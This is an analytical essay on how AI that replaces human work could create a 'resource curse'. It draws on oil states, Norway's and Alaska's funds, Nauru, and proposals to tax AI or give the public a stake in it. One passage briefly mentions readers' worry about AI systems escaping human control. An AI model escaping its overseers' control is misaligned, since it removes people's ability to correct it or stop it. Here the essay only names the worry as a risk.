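Even a greedy ruler with billions from oil would gain by building a school that more than paid for itself in taxes. Schools bring in less tax revenue in oil-funded states because the economy has fewer jobs for graduates and the ruler may prefer not to provoke people by taxing them. AI that could do graduates' work would reduce that revenue more directly, because schooling would no longer raise what people could earn.

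The ruler can also buy security from the police. For the oil-funded autocrat who fears a revolt, schools cost 100 and bring in 40, so the security they provide costs a net 60. Police who provided the same security for 70 would cost more. But if AI reduced the revenue from schooling to zero, the schools' net cost would rise to 100 and the police would be cheaper, even if AI did nothing to improve policing.

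Real rulers may also care about their people, their reputation or their religion. The condition is useful mainly because it separates people's value as taxpayers from their power to remove a government. If AI eliminates their value as taxpayers, whether the condition holds depends entirely on their power to remove the government.

### The evidence on oil and democracy

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and checked whether countries that exported more oil relative to their GDP scored lower five years later. He allowed for their earlier scores, their income, the Muslim share of their population and whether they belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil exports of about 45% of GDP, similar to those of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, lowered the predicted score by 1.5 points.

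Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm goods did not. This fits the enclave argument, because farming employs many more people for the same value of exports, and most of the money goes to them or their employers rather than to the state.

Oil harmed democracy most in poor countries. In Ross's model, an oil field producing $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people lowers the democracy score by 0.93 points if income per person is $800, but by only 0.16 points if income is $8,000.

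Ross found less support for the proposed mechanisms. When he added personal and corporate taxes to the model, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Adding government consumption reduced it by 7%, and adding military spending reduced it by 6%. These are crude tests, but they leave most of the effect unexplained. The link between taxes and democracy also faded within two or three years, which is surprising if taxation shapes institutions over generations.

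A larger problem is that countries with oil may differ from others in ways that the model leaves out. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country with itself over time. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did so, he could no longer distinguish the effect of oil from zero.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. In some of their tests, countries became slightly more democratic as their oil income rose. They thought that only eight of 53 countries that relied on natural resources might have suffered politically.

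Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that both sides were partly right. They found no strong evidence that oil harmed democracy before the 1970s. After about 1980, countries without oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. When they counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as producers, the difference was fivefold.

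They also objected to judging oil countries only against their own past. Many of these countries became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil became much more so. The improvement in oil countries is therefore no evidence that oil is harmless to democracy.

Andersen and Ross think the change came when governments took control of the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the rents from poorer countries' oil. A wave of nationalisations then transferred those rents to governments, whose share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974, according to a study that Andersen and Ross cite. They admit they cannot prove this explanation, because the data on nationalisation are too poor.

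The effect is also modest. In one of their models, a large rise in oil income, about $2,600 per person, lowers a country's democracy score by 1 to 4.7 points out of 100 over five years, depending on whether they date the change to 1980 or 1984. They estimate that oil explains about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores within authoritarian oil countries after 1984. Latin America is an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning that found dictatorships there were more likely to become democratic if they had oil.

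The best-supported claim is therefore only that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, as Ross (2013) concludes in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*. Andersen and Ross cite several studies that find no average effect on existing democracies.

If Andersen and Ross are right about nationalisation, it also matters who receives the profits from AI. A government that collects little from AI companies would not become a rentier state, however rich the companies became. Its people would avoid that political danger but would have little AI revenue to live on.

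### Equatorial Guinea and Oman

Authoritarian governments have used oil money very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Equatorial Guinea and Oman, and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine quote the comparison in The Intelligence Curse, their 2025 essay series applying the rentier argument to AI. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, resource rents in both averaged slightly more than $8,000 per person.

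Little of this money reached most people in Equatorial Guinea. A national survey in 2006 classed about 77% of the population as poor. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the government had spent only 2% to 3% of its budget on health and education in 2008 and 2011, the years with available data, and around 80% on infrastructure. Roads and public buildings can benefit everyone, but construction contracts also give officials an easy way to enrich themselves. Eibl and Hertog write that President Teodoro Obiang's small entourage controlled the oil wealth, and that the state barely existed outside the security services.

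Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 109 in 2010, still above the sub-Saharan average of 89. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 to 9. The comparison somewhat favors Oman, which had exported oil since the 1960s, while Equatorial Guinea became a major producer only in the 1990s. But by 2010 Equatorial Guinea had received large oil revenues for well over a decade.

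Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers had more reason to fear their people than Equatorial Guinea's did. A rebellion in southern Oman lasted until the mid-1970s, and the government could win support by expanding public services. On this account, Oman's government gained enough security from spending on its people to justify the cost, while Equatorial Guinea's did not.

Some writing on AI leaves out this variation. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, describes Oman, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela as rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty. This claim is hard to reconcile with Oman's mortality figures. Governments that do not need their people's taxes can still provide good public services, but people then depend on the government continuing to think this is worthwhile.

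### Why Norway was different

When Norway discovered oil in the late 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, adds that it had an effective civil service with little corruption, reliable courts, and a press that scrutinised the government. Politicians who wanted to keep the oil money for themselves would have had to get past all of these. Norway instead saved much of the money in a public fund.

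Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that relatively democratic ones did not. That is better evidence than Norway alone, because Norway had other advantages. It was already fairly rich, and Ross's model predicts less political harm from oil in richer countries. It also depended less on oil than most rentier states, with fuel exports worth about 13% of GDP in 1995, compared with 34% in Saudi Arabia.

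Norwegians also kept working and paying taxes. Drago and Laine put oil's share of state revenue at about 30%, so the government still had to raise most of its money elsewhere. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall, but its government has always needed its people's work.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people because people produce profits or taxes and because they can affect who holds power. AGI would remove the first reason. Like oil, it would need a lot of capital, and a few companies and governments might control it and earn money from it without employing many people.

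They expect reliance on AI to be worse than the resource curse. Oil runs out or demand for it falls, so oil states have some reason to build other industries and train people to work in them. AI would not run out, and it would keep getting better at replacing people. It could also do the work of soldiers and officials, whom oil states still need.

Drago and Laine accept that parents may still want human teachers, as Imas expects, but argue that the government would have no economic reason to pay for schools. They are probably right about the economic reason, but governments also fund schools because voters want them, so their argument depends on whether voters keep their power.

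One proposed measure of how much a government depends on its people's work is where its revenue comes from. In 2022, company taxes provided an average of 11.5% of government revenue in OECD countries, while Saudi Arabia got about 75% of its revenue from oil. If the share from company taxes rose towards the Saudi figure, it would show that a government relied less on its people's income. It would not show that the government was neglecting them, since Norway does not neglect its people even though its reliance on oil is also well above the OECD figure for company taxes.

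One objection from readers of the essays was that comparing Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, another of the essays' examples, proves very little because the two countries differ in so many ways. Drago and Laine pointed to Terry Lynn Karl, who argues that countries dependent on the same export tend to develop similar governments unless they built a strong state beforehand. They also cited nineteenth-century Peru, where the government used income from guano, a valuable fertiliser, to abolish a tax and avoided modernising the rest of its finances. This evidence makes the mechanism more plausible, but it does not answer the objection because it does not separate the effect of institutions from the effects of other differences between countries.

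Another reader doubted that AI companies could live off rents. An oil state can sell the same oil for decades, but an AI company that stops improving its models soon loses its customers to a rival. Competition could keep AI companies' profits low. The gains would then go to the companies and people using AI, and a government could tax those gains instead. But the government would still have little reason to invest in people's skills if AI did the work.

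Others thought that slow economic pressures mattered less than coups, propaganda or AI systems escaping human control. Drago and Laine replied that coups and lobbying would become easier as people lost their economic role. They agreed that fully automated economies would require dangerously capable AI, but argued that people who survived that danger would still face the economic one. The two concerns overlap most in the armed forces, because a government that needs few human soldiers is easier for a small group to seize.

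Drago and Laine also doubt that fear of revolt would protect people, as it seems to have done in Oman. A government could withdraw its concessions once the danger had passed. AI surveillance might let it find organisers early, and armed drones might let it defeat an uprising without relying on soldiers who could refuse to shoot.

### Coal miners and oil workers

People can also put pressure on a government by stopping work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes this as a source of leverage that automation could remove. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that workers' power to stop work helped win democratic rights in industrial countries, and that this power depended on how those countries got their energy.

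Around 1900 these countries ran on coal. Many miners worked underground in small groups, with little supervision, and the coal travelled along a few railway lines and through a few ports. Miners, railway workers and dockers who went on strike together could cut off most of a country's energy within weeks. Mitchell thinks this threat was one reason governments conceded wider voting rights and social insurance.

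Producing the same amount of energy took fewer workers with oil than with coal, and oil workers were above ground, where managers could watch them. Pipelines replaced many of the railway workers, and tankers could change course if one port closed. According to Mitchell, American planners encouraged Western Europe to switch from coal to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken the miners' unions.

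Several historical cases count against this argument. Iranian oil workers stopped the country's oil exports at the end of 1978, which helped to bring down the Shah within weeks. Ross cites work showing that the Shah's government had spent much of its oil wealth on the military, so heavy spending on repression had not protected it. Coal miners, however, often lost strikes, as they did in Britain in 1926 and 1985. Nazi Germany depended heavily on coal but had banned independent unions, so controlling a vital supply helped workers only if they could organise.

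These cases count against a simple rule that coal brings democracy and oil prevents it. They fit better with a weaker version of Mitchell's argument, in which workers' power depends on whether they can stop something essential and how quickly their employers can replace them.

By that standard, a few workers in the AI sector could remain powerful for a long time. Technicians who repair power lines or chipmaking machines might be able to stop a large part of the sector. But an AI company can often move computing work from one data centre to another, much as an oil company redirects a tanker. A small workforce is also easier to buy off. If a strike would cost the owners 1 million a day, they can afford to offer each of 20 technicians a large sum. They could not do that for 100,000 miners, who were more likely to settle for something that also benefited other people, such as pensions or the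 vote.

### Taxpayers, soldiers and officials

*Gradual Disempowerment* extends the argument about taxes to the other things governments need from people. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police and army. It cannot treat them or their families too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Soldiers can also refuse orders, and officials use their own judgement when they apply the law. If AI did these jobs, a government could carry out policies that too few people would be willing to enforce.

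The need for workers has also helped create democracies. The essay cites South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law partly for economic reasons, and democracy followed about two generations later. An authoritarian government that relied on AI could pursue growth without educating people who might later demand the vote.

Governments might adopt AI even if nobody wanted to weaken democracy. AI could make administration cheaper, and a government that kept human soldiers might fear falling behind rivals that replaced theirs. Voters could still elect politicians, but they would have less influence over what the government did if those politicians came to depend on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones.

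Paying people an income from taxes on AI would replace lost wages, but it might leave people with even less power over their government. Governments now depend on people for much of their revenue. If most people lived on government payments, that dependence would reverse, and the government could threaten to cut off its critics. The payments might still be much better than nothing, but people would need some protection against such threats.

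Like Drago and Laine, *Gradual Disempowerment* relies on historical examples and reasoning about incentives, so it cannot establish how likely any of this is. The changes would also happen at different times. A government might get most of its revenue from AI companies years before it could replace its soldiers, and during that time the army could still refuse to act against the public.

The size of the army would also matter. A government with 100,000 conscripts has to worry about what ordinary families think, because the conscripts come from those families. If it needed only 2,000 drone operators, it could choose them for their loyalty and pay them well.

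### Whether votes would be enough

The main reply to these arguments is that people in democracies already have power over the AI sector. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal treatment of AI agents, points out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. A government that voters can remove has a reason to spend on them even if they pay no tax.

Pensioners are good evidence for this. Most no longer work or serve in the army, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, and politicians are wary of cutting either. The finding that oil has no average effect on existing democracies also supports the reply, since it suggests elections can survive when a government has plenty of money from other sources.

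But neither case is a full test. Pensioners have working relatives, and most workers expect to become pensioners, so people whose work the economy needs also defend pensions. The oil-rich democracies still needed workers, soldiers and officials. An average can also hide failures such as Venezuela, which held competitive elections for four decades while depending heavily on oil, before its democracy broke down under presidents who had first won power in elections.

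The opposing view is that votes count because people are needed for other things. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that democracy's balance of power depends on ordinary people having leverage through the economic value they create. If so, the right to vote might survive for a while after people lost their economic value, but it would become easier to ignore or take away.

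The history of voting rights partly supports both views. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models an elite that gives away just enough to prevent a revolution. People know the elite could break its promises once the danger passes, so they demand something harder to reverse, such as the vote. The paper cites Aidt and Jensen's finding that European countries tended to extend voting rights between 1820 and 1938 when the threat of revolution was higher. People therefore won the vote partly because they were dangerous to ignore, but its purpose was to protect them after that danger faded. In the countries where the vote has protected people in this way, governments have continued to need their work.

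People also have to carry out an election result. If a president loses and refuses to leave, the outcome depends on whether officials, judges, police and soldiers keep obeying the president. Today the president would need thousands of them to cooperate, and many would refuse. If AI systems did most of their work and followed the president's orders, far fewer people could refuse. Voters' power therefore depends less on whether they have jobs than on who controls the AI systems used by the government and the armed forces.

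Voters would also need to act in time. If AI took the jobs of 10% of voters, the other 90% could outvote them and might prefer lower taxes to helping them. If it took the jobs of 60%, those voters could win an election, but by then companies might have spent years using their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People who still had jobs would have the most reason to protect displaced workers early if they expected to lose their own jobs later.

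Voting offers much less protection to people in countries without an advanced AI developer. They can elect a government that wants to tax or regulate foreign AI companies, but they have no vote in the countries where those companies are based. In authoritarian countries that do develop advanced AI, people would have to rely on the government's goodwill or its fear of unrest.

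## Taxes, public ownership and dividends as protection

People can receive income from a productive sector without working in it. A retired shareholder gets dividends, and a child in Alaska gets a yearly payment from the state's oil wealth. If the AI sector stopped needing most people's work, taxes and ownership could still bring them part of its income. Governments that depend on oil and mineral revenue have tried most ways of doing this. Norway built a $2.3 trillion fund, while Nauru lost nearly all of its fund.

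### Three ways to claim a share of oil income

A royalty is a charge on what a company produces or sells, whatever its costs. A resource-rent tax is a charge on what is left after costs. With public equity, the state owns a share of the project, so it pays that share of the costs and receives that share of the profit. The table shows what each would bring in from a hypothetical oil field.

| | High price: sales 100, costs 30 | Low price: sales 40, costs 30 |
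|---|---|---|
| 50% royalty | State 50, company 20 | State 20, company −10 |
| 78% rent tax | State 54.6, company 15.4 | State 7.8, company 2.2 |
| 50% public equity | State 35, company 35 | State 5, company 5 |

Royalties are the easiest to collect because officials only have to count barrels, but a high royalty can make a field unprofitable when prices fall. A rent tax takes only part of the profit, so a field that was worth running before tax is still worth running after it. But officials have to check the company's costs, because a company can pay less by exaggerating them. If the state is a part-owner, it can see the company's internal accounts, but it also shares any losses.

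The state can then spend the money, pay it out to residents, or save it in a state-owned investment fund, called a sovereign fund.

### Norway's fund

Norway taxes oil profits at 78% by adding a special petroleum tax to its ordinary company tax. Companies can immediately deduct most of the cost of a new field from their taxable profit, so the state in effect pays for much of the investment and later receives much of the profit. The state also owns stakes in many fields and about two-thirds of Equinor, the country's largest oil company.

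Norway puts the state's net oil revenue into a sovereign fund. Under a guideline from 2001, governments should spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, averaged over good and bad years. Governments put that return at 4% a year until 2017 and have used 3% since. On 30 September 2026 the fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), or about $2.3 trillion, according to Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026). That is about $410,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. Spending 3% of the fund would provide about $12,000 per person a year, which Norwegians receive as public services and lower taxes, not as cash.

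Investment returns now affect the fund's value much more than new oil money does. In the first half of 2026, the fund earned 1,753 billion kroner on its investments and received only 89 billion in new money, according to *The investments* (2026), a report by its manager, NBIM. Shares make up 72% of the fund and include stakes in many of the companies that sell AI chips and services. A country with money to invest can therefore own part of the AI sector without having its own AI developer, but it also shares the risk. In the third quarter, the fund's value fell by 670 billion kroner, more than seven times the new money it had received in the first half.

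### What Alaska's dividend does for work and poverty

Alaska pays part of its oil wealth directly to residents. It received about $900 million from oil leases in 1969, and legislators soon spent it. Voters responded in 1976 by amending the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties and similar income into a permanent fund (Lester 2025, *The (Im)permanent Fund Dividend*). Since 1982 the state has used some of the fund's earnings to pay a yearly dividend to nearly everyone who has lived there for at least a year, including children.

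Alaska's dividend was $331 in 1984 and $2,072 in 2015, and it has usually exceeded $1,000 since 1996. In 2026 nearly 600,000 people were due to receive $1,000 each, plus $200 towards energy costs, according to the governor's office notice *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compares Alaska with other states to find out whether the payments discouraged work. It uses the synthetic control method that Bahar and Wright applied to data centres. The dividend had no detectable effect on the share of people with a job. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%, either because some full-time workers cut their hours or because people who would not otherwise have worked took part-time jobs.

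Jones and Marinescu think two effects may have cancelled out. Studies of lottery winners suggest that the extra income alone would have lowered the employment rate by about 1.7 percentage points. But people also spend their dividends, and studies of other increases in local spending suggest that this would raise employment by about 1 point. Their main estimate of the combined effect is a rise of 0.1 points, slightly higher than those figures imply. Employment also held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell outside the state, which fits this explanation.

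The second effect would weaken if local businesses used AI and robots instead of hiring. But a fall in employment would matter less in an economy that did not need people's work. The Alaskan results provide little evidence about the effects of a payment large enough to live on, because the average family received only about $3,900 a year.

Berman (2024), in *A rising tide that lifts all boats*, estimates that since 1990 even this modest dividend has lowered the number of Alaskans below the US poverty line by 20% to 40%. Among rural Indigenous Alaskans, the poverty rate fell from 28% to less than 22%. As many as 15% of children would have been in poor families without the dividend, compared with 10% with it. The effect has shrunk somewhat since 2000 because the dividend has not kept up with inflation.

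### The fight over the amount

A state law bases the dividend formula on five years of the fund's earnings. In 2016 the formula would have given each resident about $2,052. Oil prices had fallen and the state was short of money, so Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the $1.36 billion needed for the dividends. One serving and two former legislators sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend needed approval in each year's budget, like other spending, and that the governor could veto it.

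Since then the state has paid less than the formula requires. Keithley (2026), who campaigns for larger dividends, estimates in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* that the 2019 dividend would have been $2,910 under the formula, instead of the $1,606 that residents received.

Sabbatini's *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget* reports that Alaska's governor proposed a dividend of about $3,650 in the 2026 budget. It would have cost $2.4 billion and left a deficit of $1.5 billion. The House voted for $1,500 and the Senate for $1,000, and they settled on $1,000 plus an energy payment. A larger dividend would have required drawing on the state's reserves, which takes a three-quarters vote in both chambers. The Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote* reports that the House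 passed the deal by 21 votes to 19. Republicans wanted more of an oil windfall to go to residents, while the majority preferred to spend it on schools and other services.

The fund has continued to grow. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) puts its value at $91.9 billion and reports that its $3.8 billion payment to the state provided about two-thirds of Alaska's unrestricted revenue. A $1,000 dividend costs $674 million, less than a fifth of that payment. The state constitution prevents legislators from spending the fund's principal, but they decide how to divide the earnings between dividends and public services. The 2025 dividend was the lowest ever after inflation, and the 2026 dividend was the same dollar amount, excluding the energy payment.

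Alaska has no personal income tax or statewide sales tax, so cutting the dividend is one way to pay for schools without introducing either. But a cut takes the same amount from every resident. A loss of $1,000 is 5% of a $20,000 income and 0.5% of a $200,000 income. A government could face the same pressure to cut an AI dividend if falling wages reduced its other tax revenue and it needed the AI income to run hospitals and schools.

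### How Nauru lost its fund

Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, shows what can happen when a government can spend a fund's capital as well as its returns. Foreign companies and governments began mining the island's phosphate for fertiliser in the early twentieth century. After independence in 1968, Nauru sold the remaining phosphate for its own benefit and put part of the income into a trust.

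For a time, Nauruans lived much as some people hope to live on the income from AI. The government charged no income tax, provided free education and health care, and employed most Nauruans who had jobs, while immigrants did most of the mining. Nauru's trust was worth well over A$1 billion in 1975, according to Dauvergne's *A Dark History of the World's Smallest Island Nation*, but at most A$30 million by 2004.

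Nauru's government bought ships, aircraft and hotels abroad, and The Cove's *Facts and figures* adds that it funded a disastrous London musical about Leonardo da Vinci. It also ran repeated deficits and borrowed heavily from the trust to cover them. The phosphate was almost gone by 2004, when the country was defaulting on its loans and let Australia help manage its finances. The economist Helen Hughes estimated that with sensible investment the trust could have been worth A$8 billion by then.

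Nauru has a new fund, which is meant to start paying for education, health and infrastructure after 2033. Australia, Taiwan and New Zealand contributed to it and had members on the committee in charge when ITFN (2022), a background note on the fund, was written. Outside members can make it harder for one government to empty a fund, but they also give other countries a say over Nauruans' money.

### Taxing AI

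When wages fall, governments lose income tax revenue just as more people need help. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider how to replace that revenue at two stages of AI's development. In the first, AI displaces workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so taxes on consumption could become the main source of revenue.

Consumption taxes can help the poor, despite their reputation for hurting them, if the government shares out the proceeds equally. Suppose one owner spends 200 a year and nine other people spend 10 each. A 20% tax on their spending raises 58, or 5.8 per person. The nine each pay 2 and get back 5.8, a net gain of 3.8. If the owner spends only 50 and invests the other 150 in data centres, the tax raises 28, and each of the nine gains only 0.8.

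In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AGI systems produce most of the economy's output and use a growing share of it themselves. Taxing what people consume may then raise too little, much as it does when an owner invests most of the money instead of spending it. Korinek and Lockwood therefore consider taxing the AGI systems directly, which they compare to harvesting a forest or a fish stock. Taking more today leaves less to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how much people prefer income now to income later.

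Suppose an AI sector has resources of 100 and would grow by 10% a year if untaxed. The government takes a fixed share of the sector's resources at the end of each year.

| Share taken each year | Payment in year 1 | Payment in year 8 | Payment in year 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 3.4 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 20 | 9.6 | 2.2 |

The lowest tax rate eventually pays people the most, but somebody with no wages or savings cannot wait 22 years for a decent income. Excluded people might reasonably prefer a high tax even though it slows the sector's growth, while people with other income could wait.

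Policymakers could also charge for each chip, hour of computing or token, the small unit of text by which companies often price AI use. These charges are similar to royalties because they depend on what a company uses or sells rather than on its profit. They could raise money from a company that reported no profit, but they could also make low-value uses of AI, such as cheap tutoring, unprofitable.

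The effect of a tax on AI also depends on who uses the AI. Korinek and Lockwood's article *The future of tax policy* (2026) distinguishes AI services for final consumers from AI that companies use in production. A tax on a household's chatbot subscription is an ordinary consumption tax. The same tax on a laboratory that uses AI to design a drug raises the cost of making the drug and may stop the laboratory from developing it.

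Taxes on rents avoid much of this problem, because the asset exists whether or not anyone taxes it. Korinek and Lockwood give unimproved land, rights to use radio frequencies and unique datasets as examples. Land under data centres is easy to find and value, but a dataset is much harder to value.

Korinek has an unpaid position on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, but the company had no input into the paper. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a comment on the paper, Weinzierl (2025) compares the changes AI may require with the introduction of the welfare state and the modern income tax, and notes that such reforms sometimes came late. Delay could hurt people if wages fell quickly, since they would need the money before a new tax had raised it.

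### Public stakes and what they could pay

A government can get a stake in an AI company by buying shares, by taking them in return for subsidies, or by requiring the company to issue new ones to a public fund. Buying shares at a fair price does not make the public richer straight away, because the price already reflects the profits that investors expect. The shares will earn more than other investments only if AI does better than the market expected. Shares that the government gets for free transfer wealth from the existing owners to the public, much as a tax does.

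The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised the company. Intel was not paying dividends at the time, so the government would have had no income from the stake to distribute to residents unless it sold some of its shares.

The yearly payment that a public stake could fund is:

payment per person = GDP per person × AI sector's share of GDP × profit share × share of profit paid out × public stake

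Suppose a country has a GDP of $90,000 per person, close to that of the United States, and its AI sector produces 20% of GDP. After tax and replacing worn-out equipment, 40% of the sector's output is profit. The sector pays out half of this profit and reinvests the rest. If the public owns a quarter of the sector, each person receives 90,000 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = $900 a year.

| What changes | Yearly payment per person |
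|---|---|
| Starting point | $900 |
| The sector pays out all its profit | $1,800 |
| The sector grows to 50% of GDP, with GDP unchanged | $2,250 |
| The sector is 50% of GDP, and GDP doubles | $4,500 |
| The sector is 50% of a doubled GDP, and the public owns half of it | $9,000 |

The starting figure is close to Alaska's dividend, so it might reduce poverty but could not replace a wage. Pay and benefits in the United States come to about $45,000 per resident, 50 times the starting figure. Even the $9,000 in the last row is well below the US poverty line for a person living alone, about $16,000. With that payment, a family of four would receive $36,000, slightly above its poverty line, if children received full shares as they do in Alaska.

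Paying out more would raise the dividend now but leave less for growth, as with the harvesting tax. The table also leaves out the ordinary taxes the state would collect from the sector. Still, the calculation suggests that a minority stake could support people comfortably only if AI made the economy much larger or if they also had other income.

Companies can also promise in advance to share very large profits, an arrangement known as a windfall clause. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns so that if AGI came to dominate the economy, profits above the cap would benefit the world. Drago and Laine point out that the company then moved to remove the cap. Its October 2025 restructuring replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave about 26% of the company to its non-profit foundation. The foundation could still use its stake for the public's benefit, but the public has no right to a payment.

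### Giving more people access to AI

Some proposals would help people earn money with AI themselves instead of receiving a share of someone else's income. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, shares Drago and Laine's worry that governments could neglect their people. His *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* recommends making AI tools cheaper and training as many people as possible to use them.

Ng also considers the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that AI companies will want to sell to everybody, as the carmaker Tesla does. He answers that Tesla sells only to people who earn enough to buy a car. Cheaper AI tools would let more people buy them, but access to AI does not guarantee an income. If a bookkeeper and her customers can all use AI that does the accounts by itself, her customers no longer need her. Ng's remedy, wider access to AI, works best while people using AI can still do something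 that AI cannot do alone. He presents it as the best bet, but says he is not sure what the answer is.

In the short term, Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. In the long term, they want AI systems that serve individual users, so that ordinary people keep some control in an AI economy. They also want better defences against AI disasters, partly because fear of such disasters encourages governments to concentrate AI in a few hands. They want institutions to become more democratic as well.

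A personal AI system could earn money for someone without work. But if everybody has the same system, competition will push its earnings down towards the cost of the computing it uses. People would make a profit only if they also had something scarce, such as local knowledge, loyal customers or their own computing capacity. Giving each person a share of computing capacity would therefore protect incomes better than giving everyone the same software, but it would be much more expensive.

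### How long the protection would last

An oil company cannot move a Norwegian oil field to a country with lower taxes, but an AI company's patents, software and profits are much easier to move. Suppose an AI company earns 100 a year, would pay 15% tax abroad, and would face moving costs equivalent to 20 a year. It gains by moving if the tax at home is above 35%, so a rate of 78%, which Norway charges on oil profits, could leave the government with nothing. If staying gave the company access to cheap power or important customers worth another 30 a year, the government could charge up to 65%.

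Taxes are more durable when they fall on things that cannot easily leave the country. Data centres are hard to move once they are open, though companies can build the next ones elsewhere. Customers rarely move to avoid a consumption tax, and a government can charge it on AI services from abroad. A consumption tax is therefore a more dependable source of revenue than a high tax on AI profits, but only as long as people or their governments have money to spend.

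Governments might also keep taxes low to help their own AI companies. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed AI to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind others that let their companies reinvest the money. An agreement between the main AI-producing countries would reduce this pressure, but each country would still be tempted to break it.

A transfer also depends on the people who approve it each year. Alaska's dividend goes to almost every voter, yet legislators have repeatedly paid less than the formula in state law requires. A payment only to displaced workers would have fewer defenders. Alaska's legislature first planned to pay long-standing residents more than newcomers, but the US Supreme Court rejected this in 1982. The ruling gives residents good grounds to demand an equal share, but not a share of any particular size.

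A shareholder has a stronger claim, because a company cannot pay dividends to some holders of the same kind of share and skip the others. But the company can reduce the value of the public's stake by selling new shares for less than they are worth. Suppose a company is worth 1,000 and has 100 shares, of which a public fund owns 25, worth 250. The company sells another 25 shares to insiders for 5 each, half their value. The company is now worth 1,125, or 9 per share, so the fund's stake has fallen to 225. If the company had sold the new shares for their full value of 10, the fund would own a smaller percentage of a larger company, and its stake would still be worth 250. A public fund therefore needs the right to buy new shares on the same terms as insiders, and enough money to use it.

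People who own shares can also sell them. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Inflation was very high, and many people who needed cash sold their vouchers cheaply, so a small number of buyers gained control of valuable companies. A law could stop people from selling an AI share but let them keep the dividends. That would protect them from a bad bargain, but somebody with an urgent medical bill could not sell the share to pay it. If a government holds the shares for everyone, residents cannot sell them, but the government can. People can also lose their savings without selling anything, as they did when Nauru's government spent them.

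A government can also take property by force or by changing the law, as oil-producing countries did when they nationalised foreign companies' holdings. The same could happen to people's AI shares if a future government no longer feared voters or courts. Spreading the fund's holdings across several countries would make it harder for one government to seize everything, though each country could still freeze or take the part it controlled.

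## What bargaining power host communities and countries hold

Oil-producing countries could take over foreign companies' oil fields partly because the companies could not move them. Most people live in countries where no leading AI company is based, so their governments have no such company to take over. Their bargaining power depends on whether AI companies need something from them that is hard to find elsewhere.

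### The obsolescing bargain

In his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, the economist Raymond Vernon described how power shifts between a foreign company and its host government. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the steps. Before investing, the company can choose among several countries and has skills that the host lacks, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has built a mine, it can't move it. Local people may also have learned enough to run the mine themselves, and large profits going abroad make the original terms look too generous. The government then raises taxes or takes over the mine. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" because the first agreement goes out of date.

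Suppose a mine costs 300 to build and then earns 80 a year above its running costs for ten years, or 800 in total. If we ignore interest, the government can ask for at most 500 before construction, because the company won't build unless it gets its 300 back. Once the mine is open, the company has already spent the 300. It would rather keep a little of the 800 than close the mine and get nothing, so the government could take almost all of it.

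A company that expects the government to change the terms once a mine is built may never build it. Economists call this a hold-up problem. The government can reassure investors by signing a treaty that limits its power to change the terms later. But Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal show in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* that when a few poor countries sign such treaties, they can lead all the others to sign, which leaves every one of them worse off. Each country signs to compete for investment, but the advantage disappears when its rivals sign too.

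### Botswana and De Beers

Botswana has renegotiated its diamond agreements for half a century, usually with success. De Beers mines there through Debswana, a joint venture with the government that dates from 1969, and by 1975 the state had raised its share from 15% to 50%. Jorich Loubser points out in African Arguments' *Botswana has always driven a hard bargain with De Beers* that Botswana was then a small producer. In 1976 it mined 2.4 million carats. South Africa mined 7 million and Zaire 11.8 million, but neither got a similar deal.

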